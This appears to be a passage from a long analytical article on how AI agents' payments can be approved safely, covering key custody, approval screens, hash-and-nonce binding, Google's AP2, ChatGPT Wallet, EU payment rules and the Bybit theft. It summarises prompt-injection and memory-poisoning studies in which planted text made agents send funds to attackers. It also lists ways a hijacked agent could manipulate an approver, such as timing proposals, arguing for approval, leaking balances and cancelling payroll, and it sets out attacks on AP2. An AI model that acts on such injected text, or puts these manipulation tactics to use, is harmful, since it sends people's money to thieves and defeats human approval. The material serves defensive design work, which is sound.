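In MetaMask's other setup, the user supplies a recovery phrase, a list of words from which software can work out the signing key. MetaMask tells users to put the phrase in an environment variable, a named setting that programs can read, and offers optional encryption. An agent that can run commands can often read environment variables, so a hijacked agent might copy the phrase. The trading modes that determine which payments need approval apply only to the server setup.

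| Design | Where the payment key is | Which payments a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger Agent Intent | Ledger device | All |
| Ledger Wallet CLI, MoonPay Agents | Ledger device | All |
| request-wallet-sign | User's own wallet | All that go through the tool |
| MetaMask, server setup | Protected server | Those that its checks flag |

The same agent can have the power to sign in one arrangement but not in another. Mao and colleagues use OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, as their example of an agent that controls private keys or has delegated power to sign. Ledger's instruction file lists OpenClaw among the systems that can enrol in Agent Intent, where it would have neither the keys nor the power to sign.

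### A hidden key that the agent can still use

*Model Context Contracts* (Bandara, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that combines drafting and signing. When a user types "Transfer $500 to user_2", a language model picks the matching blockchain function. The agent layer then calls the function, handles the private keys and signs the transaction. Nobody reviews the finished transaction before it is signed, so if the model picks the wrong recipient, the agent layer will sign it anyway.

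ElizaOS, an open-source framework for cryptocurrency agents, keeps the private key in a plug-in. The language model never sees the key, so it can't reveal it. But the model can instruct the plug-in to make a transfer, and the plug-in signs it without separate approval, so the agent still has full authority to pay.

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) connected an ElizaOS agent to an account on X and posted a reply asking it to send 0.001 ether to "my other account". The agent sent it, first on a test network and then on the main Ethereum network with real money. Marking outside posts as data, and telling the model not to obey them, stopped this attack.

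It didn't stop an attack on the agent's memory. ElizaOS kept past conversations in one database shared across users and apps. On Discord, the researchers sent a message containing an invented exchange, formatted like ElizaOS's records, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent retrieved the invented exchange and sent the test funds to the attacker's address. In another test, the researchers wrote an instruction directly into the database of an agent for the Cosmos network, telling the agent to replace the recipient of every future transfer. The agent complied, although the user had specified the right address.

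To measure how often this works, Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark of 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks, and ran it on four models. They planted the attacker's text either in the output of a tool, as in ordinary prompt injection, or in the agent's stored memory. They also varied the agent's standing instructions. One version warned it about harmful instructions, and another told it to get the user's confirmation before any transaction. The results for trading tasks give the share of attacks that succeeded:

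| Model and instructions | Text in tool output | Text in memory | Ordinary tasks completed, of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, default | 0.8% | 73.8% | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, warning | 0.3% | 56.9% | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, confirmation | 0.2% | 35.9% | 61 |
| GPT-4o, default | 75.1% | 96.2% | 68 |
| GPT-4o, warning | 21.9% | 74.3% | 71 |
| GPT-4o, confirmation | 4.1% | 43.8% | 11 |

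Almost every ordinary injection failed against Claude Sonnet 3.7, but most of the planted memories succeeded under its default instructions. Requiring confirmation helped, but GPT-4o then completed only 11 of 78 ordinary tasks, so it was safer partly because it did less. The requirement was also only text in the prompt, with the same weakness as the bookkeeper's "yes" in the chat window. One planted memory described the action as "Pre-approved, confirmation not required".

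Further training did better. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on 2,199 blockchain requests with planted memories and 3,000 harmless requests. On a set of 121 attacks against simpler tasks, the success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. The improvement was measured only against this fixed set of attacks.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The only real money moved was 0.001 ether in the researchers' demonstration, at a time when ElizaOS bots collectively managed over $25 million. The design flaw matters more than the percentages, because a plug-in that signs whatever the model requests will still do so when the model improves.

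Patlan and colleagues considered confirmation by phone or email and thought it should be a last resort, since it defeats the purpose of automation. That is reasonable for a bot that trades all day, but a firm that pays forty suppliers a month would lose much less of the benefit of automation. With a separate approver, the same attack on memory would have produced a proposal with the wrong address instead of a completed transfer. Rejecting that proposal would leave the planted text in the agent's memory, where it could redirect the next payment, so a wrong payee is a reason to inspect the agent as well as to refuse the payment.

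### What a hijacked agent can do without a key

Even an agent that cannot pay anyone has a good deal of influence over what the approver sees and when.

- It can choose the payee, or pick the wrong invoice from a real supplier.
- It can misstate units. If the proposal format has no unit field, 4800 could mean dollars or cents.
- It can choose its moment. Ledger's list of an agent's proposals includes the times when each was created and last updated, so an agent could work out when its user tends to decide quickly.
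- It can try again. The status tells it which proposals the user rejected, and it can adjust the next one.
- It can leak what it reads. Balances and supplier lists are valuable to a thief, and an agent with web access can send them out without proposing any payment. Solana payments can also carry a public memo of up to 280 characters, though the user would have to approve the payment first.
- It can argue for approval, with a plausible reason and a deadline.
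- It can cancel legitimate proposals or never submit them, and so delay payroll or a tax payment.

Repeats also happen by accident. If the connection fails just after the agent submits a proposal, the agent may not know that it arrived and may send it again. Ledger's instructions tell the agent to check before retrying. Having the queue reject a second proposal with the same invoice number is more reliable, because that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

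The payment tools can widen an agent's access to the computer. Many coding agents run in a sandbox that limits what they can reach. Ledger's instruction file has the agent run commands outside the sandbox when they use the signing device or the password store, including the command that submits a proposal. The payment key stays safe on the device, but the rest of the computer may be more exposed.

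### Which agent, and whose instruction

Each Agent Intent proposal carries the agent's signature, which the service checks. A successful check shows that software with access to the agent's private key signed that exact proposal.

The proposal to pay the account ending in 9914 would pass because the firm's own agent drafted it and signed it with the right key. The signature doesn't show whether the account number came from the bookkeeper or from the attacker's white text.

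Better protection for the agent's key would not change this. Ledger's *Ian Rogers leitet KI-Initiativen und stellt den Menschen in den Mittelpunkt* (2026), a German-language press release from April, promised hardware-based identities for agents in place of software labels that anyone can forge. These would make it harder for an outsider to impersonate the agent, but they would not stop an attacker who has taken over the real one.

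A firm can still use identity to shut out one misbehaving agent without stopping the rest, and to trace a run of bad proposals to the agent that sent them. Agent Intent also uses identity to keep each agent from reading another's proposals.

To determine who gave the instruction, the approval surface needs separate evidence, above all the user's original request. In the Cosmos test, the user had typed the correct recipient. If the approval surface had received its own copy of that request through a channel the agent could not alter, it could have compared the address in the request with the one in the draft and flagged the substitution before anyone signed.

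## The screen on which the payment is approved

The approval surface (called the Trusted Surface in the Agent Payments Protocol) gives someone a chance to stop a bad proposal from a hijacked agent. It must decode the transaction the signer will sign and show what that transaction will do. It must also get the facts for checking the payment from a source the agent cannot edit, and accept the decision in a form the agent cannot produce.

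### From raw data to a readable payment

A proposal can contain both the agent's description of a payment and the data that the signer will sign. A hijacked agent can describe a payment to the timber supplier but attach data that pays somebody else. The approval screen therefore has to work out the payee and amount from the data, because a bookkeeper who sees only the agent's description could approve the wrong payment.

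Suppose the firm pays its supplier in a digital-dollar token on Ethereum. The data is a long string of hexadecimal digits, which run from 0 to 9 and then a to f. It starts with a9059cbb, a short code for a function named "transfer". The next 64 digits hold the recipient's address and the last 64 hold the amount, both padded with zeros. An amount of $4,800 appears as 11e1a3000, or 4,800,000,000 in decimal, because the token's smallest unit is a millionth of a dollar. Many other tokens use eighteen decimal places instead of six. Software that applied eighteen places to this token would show the bookkeeper a payment of less than a millionth of a cent.

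Even when a transaction is decoded correctly, the screen shows only the function's name and inputs. The contract, a program stored on the blockchain, determines what the function does, and anyone can write a contract whose "transfer" function transfers nothing. The thieves who robbed Bybit wrote such a contract. Bank payments are easier to check because the payee, account and amount describe nearly everything the order will do.

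Ledger's developer guide, *Signing transactions and messages*, uses the term "clear signing" for transactions that users fully understand when they sign. The guide also promises that what users see on a Ledger device is what they sign. This promise does not guarantee that users understand what they see, because it would hold even if the device displayed 64 meaningless digits and signed those same digits.

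If approval is a click on a web page, an agent that can operate the browser can approve the payment itself, whereas a button on a separate device has to be pressed by hand. Ledger gives the example of Shisa D, software that sends an agent's exact command to the device's screen in plain text, where the user holds to sign it or rejects it. Ledger argues that software confirmations can be circumvented and that a language model will try to get around a block.

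### A faithful display of the wrong account

Even a perfect device would show the $4,800 timber payment going to the account ending in 9914, because that is the payment the signer will sign. A trustworthy screen protects the bookkeeper from seeing one payment while the signer signs another, but that isn't happening here.

The approver needs the saved account number, 2207, to compare with the one on the payment. The firm's supplier record is one source for it. The approval system could also store every account she has approved and flag any new one, and some banks compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account.

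These checks can fail too. If an attacker emails the firm a change-of-bank letter in February, a clerk may update the supplier record before the March invoice arrives. The name check passes if the attacker has opened an account under a similar enough name.

A small signing device often has no internet connection of its own, so the supplier record has to reach it through the computer where the agent may be running. The attacker could change 2207 to 9914 on the way, and the screen would still show a match. To prevent this, the accounting system can sign the record, and the device can check the signature before showing the number.

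### Four places for the screen

Here is what an attacker has to control in each place where a firm might put its approval surface:

| Place | To falsify the display | To fake the approval |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's chat | The agent | The agent |
| A browser page on the same computer | The browser, the computer or the server behind the page | Anything that can click in that browser |
| A phone with biometrics | The approving app, its supplier or the phone's operating system | The same, or the phone and a way past its biometric check |
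| A dedicated device with its own screen | The device's software, or the data it uses to label transactions | The device's software, or the device and its PIN |

Approving a payment in the chat with the agent gives no protection, because the attacker who wrote the bad proposal also writes the message describing it. A browser page is safer if the agent's software keeps the agent out of the browser, but many agents are built to operate one.

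Some people run an agent on a separate computer, away from their files, to limit what a hijacked agent can read or damage. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Hardware Wallet Firm Ledger’s CTO Comments on Emergent Risks* (2026), Ledger's chief technology officer, Guillemet, argues that this isn't enough without a trusted screen, because connected devices remain vulnerable. That seems right, since the owner still has to approve payments on some device, and moving the agent doesn't make an already infected laptop safe.

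Approving the payment on a phone or dedicated device forces an attacker to compromise a second machine, provided the agent does not also run on it. Phones and dedicated devices differ mainly in how much software the attacker can try to exploit.

### Phones or dedicated devices

Ledger argues against approving payments on a phone, where the operating system draws the screen for every app. Malware that controls the operating system can show the owner one payment and submit another. A fingerprint doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that the owner touched the sensor, not what was on the screen. Phones also run browsers, open attachments and display messages from strangers, all of which give attackers ways in. A Ledger device does far less, and it keeps the key in a secure element, a chip built to resist tampering. Ledger claims that malware on a computer or phone cannot spoof the device's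 screen.

The seller is describing its own product, but its point about size is sound and goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep protection mechanisms small.

Phones have advantages that Ledger's argument leaves out. People carry them, so a payment does not have to wait until somebody gets home to a separate device. A phone's operating system keeps apps apart, and the biometric check typically runs in protected hardware that an ordinary app cannot imitate. A large screen can show the old and new account numbers beside the invoice, whereas a small one may need several pages of scrolling, which people skip. For a firm whose agent runs on an office computer, the bookkeeper's phone is already a separate machine. Ledger seems to accept part of this, since its forthcoming Atom is shaped like a phone.

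How much the difference matters depends on what happens after a bad payment. Attacking a phone's operating system can be expensive, so a thief is more likely to do it to rob a cryptocurrency wallet holding millions than a shopper who can dispute the charge.

### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (13 November 2026) describes a wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet works inside dots, OpenAI's personal agent service, and is available first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

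The user adds a card once. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports that when the agent is ready to buy something, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the chosen card. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex* adds that the screen includes shipping and recurring-payment terms where available. Without the recurring-payment terms, a $5 trial that renews at $50 a month would look like a $5 purchase.

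The user approves the payment with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network issues a token only after that approval, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. The token is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge goes to the real card. The agent and the shop never get the real number. The user keeps the card's protections for eligible disputes, and The Paypers reports that banks and networks continue to evaluate the transactions. Approval doesn't guarantee an order, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI advises users to look for the retailer's own confirmation.

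Hidden text on a shop's web page could make the agent choose a more expensive item or a different shop. The user has a fair chance of noticing if the wallet takes the merchant's name and the total from the checkout rather than from the agent. A fake shop with a plausible name is harder to catch, because the screen would show that name accurately and a first-time customer has no earlier purchase to compare it with. In that case, the right to dispute the charge would probably protect the customer more than a better screen.

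OpenAI supplies the agent and the wallet, so a faulty update, a dishonest employee or an intruder in its systems could affect both the draft and the approval screen. If the wallet displayed $40 while requesting a payment of $400, the face scan would still succeed, because it checks only the user's face. Other companies control some of the later steps, because the network issues the token and the bank can decline the charge. But they can catch this fraud only if they receive the figure the user approved and compare it with the charge, or if $400 looks unusual for that customer.

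The wallet also records each approval, and this record could help a user prove what the agent had permission to buy. The record is weaker evidence if only OpenAI keeps it, since OpenAI's own software would be under suspicion in a dispute.

The wallet is still a reasonable design for buying shoes, because it keeps the card number away from the agent, and a hijacked agent is a much more common danger than a hijacked OpenAI. For a payment that nobody can reverse, an approval screen from a different supplier would be worth the inconvenience.

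### A European rule that almost required a separate channel

European regulators faced the same choice before AI agents could shop. An EU directive, PSD2, required the European Banking Authority (EBA) to draft detailed rules for approving electronic payments. The EBA's *Consultation Paper On the draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2016) proposed, in draft Article 2(2)(b), that the channel, device or mobile application that displays the amount and payee to the payer "shall be independent or segregated from" the one used to start the payment. The EBA said the rule was meant to prevent anybody from manipulating these details during initiation.

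The draft rule would have come close to legally requiring an approval surface for agents. Because the agent starts the payment, something else would have had to display it. The rule allowed a segregated mobile application instead of a second device, so two apps on one phone might have satisfied it.

The final version, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), still requires providers to link the approval of a remote payment to its amount and payee. Article 5 also requires them to protect the authenticity and integrity of the information the payer sees. It omits the draft's sentence about an independent or segregated channel. Article 9 separately requires providers to protect phones and other multi-purpose devices with measures such as separated secure execution environments, which keep sensitive software apart from the rest of the device, and mechanisms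 to detect tampering.

The most likely reason for the change is that a strict reading of the EBA's draft could have made it awkward for customers to start and approve a payment in one banking app on a phone, as many now do. Most respondents to the EBA's earlier discussion paper wanted to allow a single mobile device to serve both as one proof of identity and as the means of reading another, as long as the procedure reduced the risk of a compromised device. Most also wanted broad principles instead of prescribed technology. The EBA agreed on both points in 2016 but kept the segregated display in its draft. It acknowledged a conflict between high security and convenience, giving one-click payments as an example.

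The final rule sets a goal and lets the provider choose the method. A bank can meet the goal with a separate display, but showing the proposal in the same app where the customer's agent drafted it does not by itself break the rule.

### The theft from Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, including 401,347 ether. The money was in a cold wallet, reserved for long-term storage, and moving it required signatures from at least three people. The thieves did not steal the signing keys. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), by researchers at the security company NCC Group, reconstructs what they did instead.

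Bybit's signers used the web page of Safe, a widely used multi-signature wallet. The attackers compromised the computer of a Safe developer and used it to add malicious code to the page. The code acted only for a list of two wallets, one of them Bybit's, so other customers would have seen nothing wrong. When a Bybit signer approved an ordinary transfer, this happened:

1. The code saved a copy of the real transaction.
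2. It replaced the destination, the data and the type of operation, and set the amount of ether to zero.
3. The page sent the altered transaction to the signer's own wallet, which asked for approval and signed it.
4. The code put the original details back, and the page sent them to Safe's server along with the signature on the altered version.

The next signer loaded the transaction from Safe's server. Rivas and colleagues infer that the Safe page showed the transfer Bybit had intended, because the server had received the original details. When that person signed, the same substitution happened again.

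The signature in step 4 did not match the details beside it. A simple check would have exposed the mismatch, but Safe's server did not run one at the time. Safe has since added the check, and Rivas and colleagues confirmed that the server now rejects such proposals.

The altered transaction gave the attackers control of the wallet. A Safe wallet consists of a small contract, the proxy, which holds the money, and a second contract with the rules for spending it. The proxy stores the second contract's address in the first slot of its memory. The attackers' transaction used an operation called "delegatecall", which makes a wallet run another contract's code as if it were its own and lets that code change the wallet's memory.

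The proxy ran code from a contract that the attackers had written. The contract's only function was named "transfer" and took the same inputs as an ordinary token transfer, so the data began with a9059cbb, as it would for any such transfer. But instead of moving tokens, the function wrote the address in the recipient field into the first memory slot. From then on, the attackers controlled the proxy and could empty it.

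Once they had enough signatures, the attackers sent the transaction to the network themselves. The wallet's contract accepted a properly signed transaction from anyone.

### What the signers' devices could show

Nobody had altered the signers' devices, so a readable screen could still have revealed the swap. Rivas and colleagues recreated the two signing requests in MetaMask, a browser wallet, and showed how such a request appears on a Trezor Model T, a hardware wallet. Both support EIP-712, a standard for signing named fields instead of an unlabelled block of data. A signer with such a device could have read the destination, the data and the operation type.

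The altered request contained evidence of the theft, but it was hard to recognise. The destination and data were long strings of digits. The most important difference was in the operation field, which had changed from 0, an ordinary call, to 1, a delegatecall. Even that did not prove theft, because Bybit had signed a legitimate delegatecall on 14 January to move another token. A signer who noticed the 1 would have had to remember that this transfer should have had a 0.

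A device without EIP-712 support would have shown signers even less. Blind signing means approving data whose real effect the signing device does not show in readable form. Rivas and colleagues conclude that Bybit's signers did this and trusted the Safe page. This is a well-supported inference about what the signers saw, based on the attackers' code and re-created screens rather than recordings of the signers' own devices.

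Three signatures gave little more protection than one because a single piece of code on the shared page deceived every signer. A signer who decoded the transaction with different software would have had a real chance of raising the alarm. That signer would also need the authority to stop the others, because if a wallet accepts any three signatures, three signers can approve a payment even when a fourth refuses.

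Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet. Bybit mostly needed to send ether and tokens, and a contract limited to those transfers would not have allowed delegatecalls to arbitrary contracts. Devices could then have displayed each transfer in plain fields.

They also suggest an internal service that checks transactions against fixed policies. Such a service might have rejected any operation marked 1, or any destination outside a short list. But the attackers sent the final transaction directly to the network, so a service that checked only transactions sent by Bybit would have missed it. The service would have to hold one of the required keys, or the wallet's contract would have to enforce the policies.

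### Descriptions that devices can read

EIP-712 labels the outer fields of a transaction but leaves the data field as digits, even when it contains instructions to another contract. ERC-7730, a format that Ledger's engineers proposed in 2024, is meant to make that field readable. Somebody writes a small file that lists a contract's functions and specifies how to display each input. With the right file, a wallet can turn the token payment to the timber supplier into "Send 4,800 USDC", followed by the recipient. The file can also mark a field as a call to another contract, so that the wallet looks for a second file and decodes the inner instructions too.

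A file applies only to particular contracts at particular addresses. This would have helped at Bybit, because the attackers' contract was not the token contract it imitated, so a wallet should have found no trusted file for it. A strict device would then refuse to sign. A more permissive one would show the raw digits with a warning, and the signer would be blind signing again. People who see that warning every week on harmless transactions will probably approve the dangerous one too.

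The format moves some trust to whoever writes and reviews the files. If a file labels an input wrongly, every device that uses the file will show the same wrong label, however many signers there are. A device without its own internet connection has to receive the file through a computer or phone, so it needs to check that a reviewer it trusts has signed the file. The file describes a function's inputs but can't guarantee what the contract's code will do with them.

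### Checking the hash on a second machine

Signers can also compare hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data, here 64 hexadecimal digits, and changing any part of the data produces a completely different hash. Some devices show the hash of the transaction they are about to sign, even when they cannot decode the transaction itself. The signer enters the intended transaction on a second computer, calculates its hash there and checks that the two hashes match.

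This check would very likely have caught the Bybit attack if the signers' devices displayed a hash. The second computer would have calculated the hash of the intended transfer, and the signer's device would have shown the hash of the altered transaction. Even a signer who copied the details from Safe's server would have seen a mismatch, because the attackers' code had put the original details back there.

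That last piece of luck depended on how these attackers hid the swap. If they had stored the altered transaction on the server and changed only what the page displayed, a second computer that fetched its data from the server would have produced a matching hash. Matching hashes show only that two machines have the same data, not that the data is safe to sign. The second computer therefore needs to get the payment details from the firm's own instruction, or decode the data independently and show the result to the signer.

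Many people would check only the first four and last four digits of a long code. Eight hexadecimal digits have 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations. An attacker who can vary some unimportant field in the malicious transaction can keep trying values until those eight digits match, which a modern graphics card could probably do within minutes. Matching all 64 digits is far beyond any computer, so the security of the check depends on how many digits the signer compares.

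## Tying the approval to one exact payment

A bookkeeper approves a payment of $4,800 to the timber supplier's account ending in 2207. The approval surface replies "proposal 31: approved" to the agent, which has been hijacked. The agent changes the account to one ending in 9914, then forwards the reply and the payment details to the signer. The screen was accurate and the bookkeeper checked it properly, but the thief still gets the money because the reply doesn't include the amount or account she approved.

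Binding prevents this by making an approval valid for only one exact transaction. Companies had the problem before they had AI agents. *Provable Authority*, a ChainIT white paper by Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), describes how two people can approve payments on a screen that doesn't match the file the company later sends, and how a company can wire money to an account that changed after somebody approved the invoice.

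### Hash, nonce and expiry

To bind an approval, the approval surface puts the details of the payment into one record, *d*. It contains the payer, payee, account, amount, currency and payment network, plus two items that exist only for security, a nonce and an expiry time. The approval surface computes the record's hash, *h* = H(*d*), and signs it with a key that the agent cannot use:

σ = Sign(*sk*, *h*)

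When the signer receives an order to pay, it builds a new record *d*′ from the fields of that order, computes H(*d*′) and runs Verify(*pk*, H(*d*′), σ). If the agent has changed the account from 2207 to 9914, the hash is different and the check fails. The signer has to compute the hash itself from the order it will send. If it accepts a hash from the agent, the agent can supply the old hash with the new account.

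A nonce is a number that the approval surface uses only once. Without it, the agent could submit the same approved payment twice, and both copies would have a correct signature. The signer keeps a list of the nonces it has seen and refuses repeats. The expiry time stops the agent from using an approval weeks later, when the firm may have already paid the supplier some other way. It also lets the signer delete a nonce once the approval containing it has expired.

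Suppose the bookkeeper approves $4,800 to the account ending in 2207, valid until Friday at 5 p.m.

| What the agent does | Does the hash change? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the amount to $4,900 | Yes | The signature check fails |
| Changes the account to 9914 | Yes | The signature check fails |
| Submits the approved payment twice | No | The signer refuses the repeated nonce |
| Submits it on Saturday | No | The approval has expired |
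| Writes in a new nonce or a later deadline | Yes | The signature check fails |
| Put 9914 in the proposal before she approved it | No | The payment passes every check |

Binding doesn't help with the original invoice fraud, shown in the last row. If the bookkeeper approves a payment to the wrong account, her signature only prevents the account from being changed afterward.

The record also needs an unambiguous format. If software joins the fields without separators, account 2207 and an amount of 480000 cents become 2207480000, and so do account 22074 and an amount of 80000 cents. The two payments would then have the same hash, and a signature approving one would also be valid for the other.

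Blockchains do much of this automatically, because the signature covers the whole transaction, but they differ on expiry. Ethereum numbers each account's transactions in sequence, so nobody can replay one. But an ordinary Ethereum transaction has no deadline, so a signed one that hasn't been executed stays usable until the owner uses its number for another transaction. A Solana transaction normally expires after a minute or two.

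With an ordinary bank transfer, the bank never sees the bookkeeper's signed approval. Only the signer checks it, so an attacker who controls the signer can skip the check. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to fix this for purchases by having the parties that execute the payment also check the approval.

### A purchase under the Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. The version described here is 0.2, which *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) dates to April 2026. Work on the standard now continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its sign-in standards.

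AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. The merchant checks a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods. The companies that handle the money check Payment Mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses a $199 pair of sneakers as its running example. With the buyer present, the purchase goes like this:

1. The shopping agent, which is the drafting agent, assembles a cart with the merchant. The merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the total.
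2. The agent asks the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which cards are available and picks one.
3. The agent drafts both mandates. The Checkout Mandate contains the merchant's signed checkout and its hash. The Payment Mandate contains the payee, the amount, the card and the same hash.
4. The Trusted Surface shows the buyer the contents of the mandates, checks who she is (with a fingerprint, say) and signs them once she agrees.
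5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider and receives a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, whose payment processor charges the card.
7. The processor signs a payment receipt and the merchant signs a checkout receipt. Each receipt records success or an error and contains the hash of the mandate it answers.

Because both mandates contain the hash of the same checkout, a thief who steals the Payment Mandate for the sneakers can't use it to pay for a television. The shared hash must also not reveal the cart to companies that only handle the payment. Otherwise, someone who knew the shop's catalogue could hash likely carts until one matched. AP2 prevents this by requiring randomness in the merchant's signature, which is part of the hashed text.

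The merchant verifies the Checkout Mandate and confirms that its hash matches the latest checkout. If the price has gone up since the buyer approved, the merchant has issued a new checkout with a new hash, so the old approval no longer matches. The credential provider, and the card network if it takes part, verifies the Payment Mandate before releasing a token. The processor confirms that the token is "appropriately scoped" to this checkout.

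No step explicitly requires anyone to compare the amount in the Payment Mandate with the total in the checkout, though a careful processor would do so as part of checking the scope. In the sneaker example, the checkout total is 199.0, in dollars, and the Payment Mandate amount is 19900, in cents, so software that compares them must convert the units correctly. The mandates' expiry times are also optional, so a developer can follow the format and still produce approvals with no deadline.

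The Trusted Surface is the only role that a language model must not run. Merchants, processors and credential providers may use language models as long as deterministic code makes the required checks. AP2's designers set these rules because they assume nobody can prevent prompt injection, and they treat every agent as a potential attacker.

Keeping language models out of the Trusted Surface doesn't guarantee an accurate confirmation screen. In another of the documentation's examples, an agent asks a wallet to approve the purchase of a $150 rabbit. The agent writes both the text for the screen and the mandates, which are separate parts of the request. A wallet that displayed the text and signed the mandates without comparing them would let a hijacked agent show $150 and charge $1,500. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the Trusted Surface sign only the data it displayed.

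### Who may play which role

The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, allows one entity to play several or all five roles. The company behind the shopping agent could also provide the Trusted Surface and act as the credential provider. A merchant could also be the credential provider, and then a merchant that wanted to overcharge would be checking the mandate meant to prevent that.

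This concession is understandable, because few companies would adopt a protocol that needed five separate firms for every sale. The protection against prompt injection still works as long as the company keeps the signing key away from its own agent. But the arrangement shares ChatGPT Wallet's weakness, because one faulty update could change the screen, sign the mandates, release the token and write the receipts, and all the hashes would match.

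The specification also offers two ways to decide whether to trust a signature. In the user credential model, an issuer outside the agent's company, such as the buyer's bank, vouches for the Trusted Surface. In the trusted agent provider model, merchants and payment companies keep a list of agent providers they trust, and the provider signs with its own key after getting the buyer's consent on its own screen. The second model is easier to start using because nobody has to issue the buyer a credential first.

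In the trusted agent provider model, the signature shows only that the provider's system issued the mandate, so the merchant has to trust the provider's claim that the buyer agreed. The provider must keep its agent from reaching the key or using it without the Trusted Surface, but the merchant can't tell from the signature whether it has done so. A stolen provider key could let a thief sign mandates in the name of any of the provider's customers, while a stolen buyer's key endangers only one buyer.

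I think either concession is tolerable on its own, at least for cards with dispute rights. Together they let one company draft the order, show it to the buyer, sign for her and then confirm that the signature is valid.

 

### Attacks on the protocol

Most published attacks target the agent before anyone signs, rather than the cryptography. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested a buyer-present version of AP2 with prompt injection and argued that mandates protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning that produced it. According to Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, the test consisted of only ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes, on a single model.

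Louck and colleagues ran a much larger set of tests on AP2's sample agents, using the inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite models the samples specify. A malicious merchant controlled the text of a product listing.

| What the merchant's text did | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to look up another user's payment methods | 90% |
| Told the agent to alter the cart, so that it no longer matched what the user saw | 56% |
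| Made a factual claim that steered the agent to a more expensive product | 73.3% |

The factual claims are the hardest to defend against. They concerned stock or how products were related. An example would be a statement that the cheaper shoe has been discontinued, which contains no instruction for a model to refuse. Claims like these worked on all seventeen Google models in the study, but succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one of the two models from other vendors.

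These percentages are for attacks on the agent, and a buyer who reads the Trusted Surface can still refuse a bad cart. In the buyer-present sample, her review is the only limit on the agent's spending, because the sample sets no constraints on price or merchant. Refusing the cart wouldn't undo the lookup of another user's payment methods, which happens before any mandate exists and reveals descriptions such as "Mastercard ending in 4242".

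Louck and colleagues' defence extends binding to earlier steps. It ties each lookup of payment methods to the session that requested it, and each item in the cart to the listing the user saw. In their tests, this blocked the first two attacks in the table and rejected no legitimate purchases. These checks can't block the factual claims, since the cart matches the listing, so the defence also asks the user to confirm any spending that her original request didn't authorise.

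Other attacks exploit details that the signature doesn't cover. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) addresses weaknesses in version 0.1 that let someone reuse a valid mandate in a different setting. It proposes adding a hash of the setting itself:

H = SHA256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

SHA256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining the fields. The party that checks the mandate recomputes this hash from the request it received, so a mandate for one merchant fails at another.

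Version 0.2 has its own defences against replay, but Aviv and colleagues showed how to bypass them. When the shopping agent searches for a merchant, the attacker replies with an address that differs from the genuine one by a single character, a digit 1 in place of a letter l. An agent that allows loose matches accepts the address and falls back to version 0.1, which lacks those defences. Requiring an exact match prevents this.

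In another demonstration, a fraudster uses a stolen card with his own shopping agent. Google's sample code lets the agent attach risk information to the Payment Mandate without protecting it from changes. The fraudster writes there that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check, so the processor skips the real one. Every signature is still valid because none of them covers the risk information.

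Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high risk. They had no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. Their demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a real service.

In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) modelled AP2 and three other protocols in Tamarin, a program that searches the possible sequences of messages for one that breaks a stated rule, such as that one approval never causes two payments. They examined 86 cases, reproduced 46 that were already known or served to calibrate the models, and reported 40 new inconsistencies across the four protocols. Each inconsistency is a place where the rules permit a bad outcome, which does not necessarily make it a working theft. The researchers confirmed ten representative findings with code or detailed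 traces.

### European codes and card tokens

Since 2019, European banks have had to bind approvals to payments under a requirement called dynamic linking, which was kept in the rules that dropped the EBA's separate display. When a customer approves a remote payment, her bank generates an authentication code for that specific amount and payee. The bank may accept the code only once, and any change to the amount or payee must make it invalid. A code for the account ending in 2207 would therefore fail for the one ending in 9914, if the bank identifies the payee by account number and not just by name.

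Batches of payments get less protection because the rule requires the code to match only the total and the list of payees, not each amount. Suppose a firm approves €4,800 for its timber supplier and €200 for a courier. An agent that swapped the two amounts would leave the total and the payees unchanged. A bank can choose to tie the code to each payee and amount, and it should do so for files that an agent prepared. Some companies that use dedicated corporate payment systems are exempt from these authentication rules if regulators accept that their systems are equally secure.

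Dynamic linking covers less than a pair of AP2 mandates because it leaves out the goods. If an agent swapped the sneakers for another pair at the same price from the same shop, the checkout hash would change, but the European code would still be valid. But the European rule is law, and banks already enforce it. A Payment Mandate contains an amount and a payee, so a bank could generate its code from one, but the bank must still authenticate the customer even if the merchant accepts the mandate.

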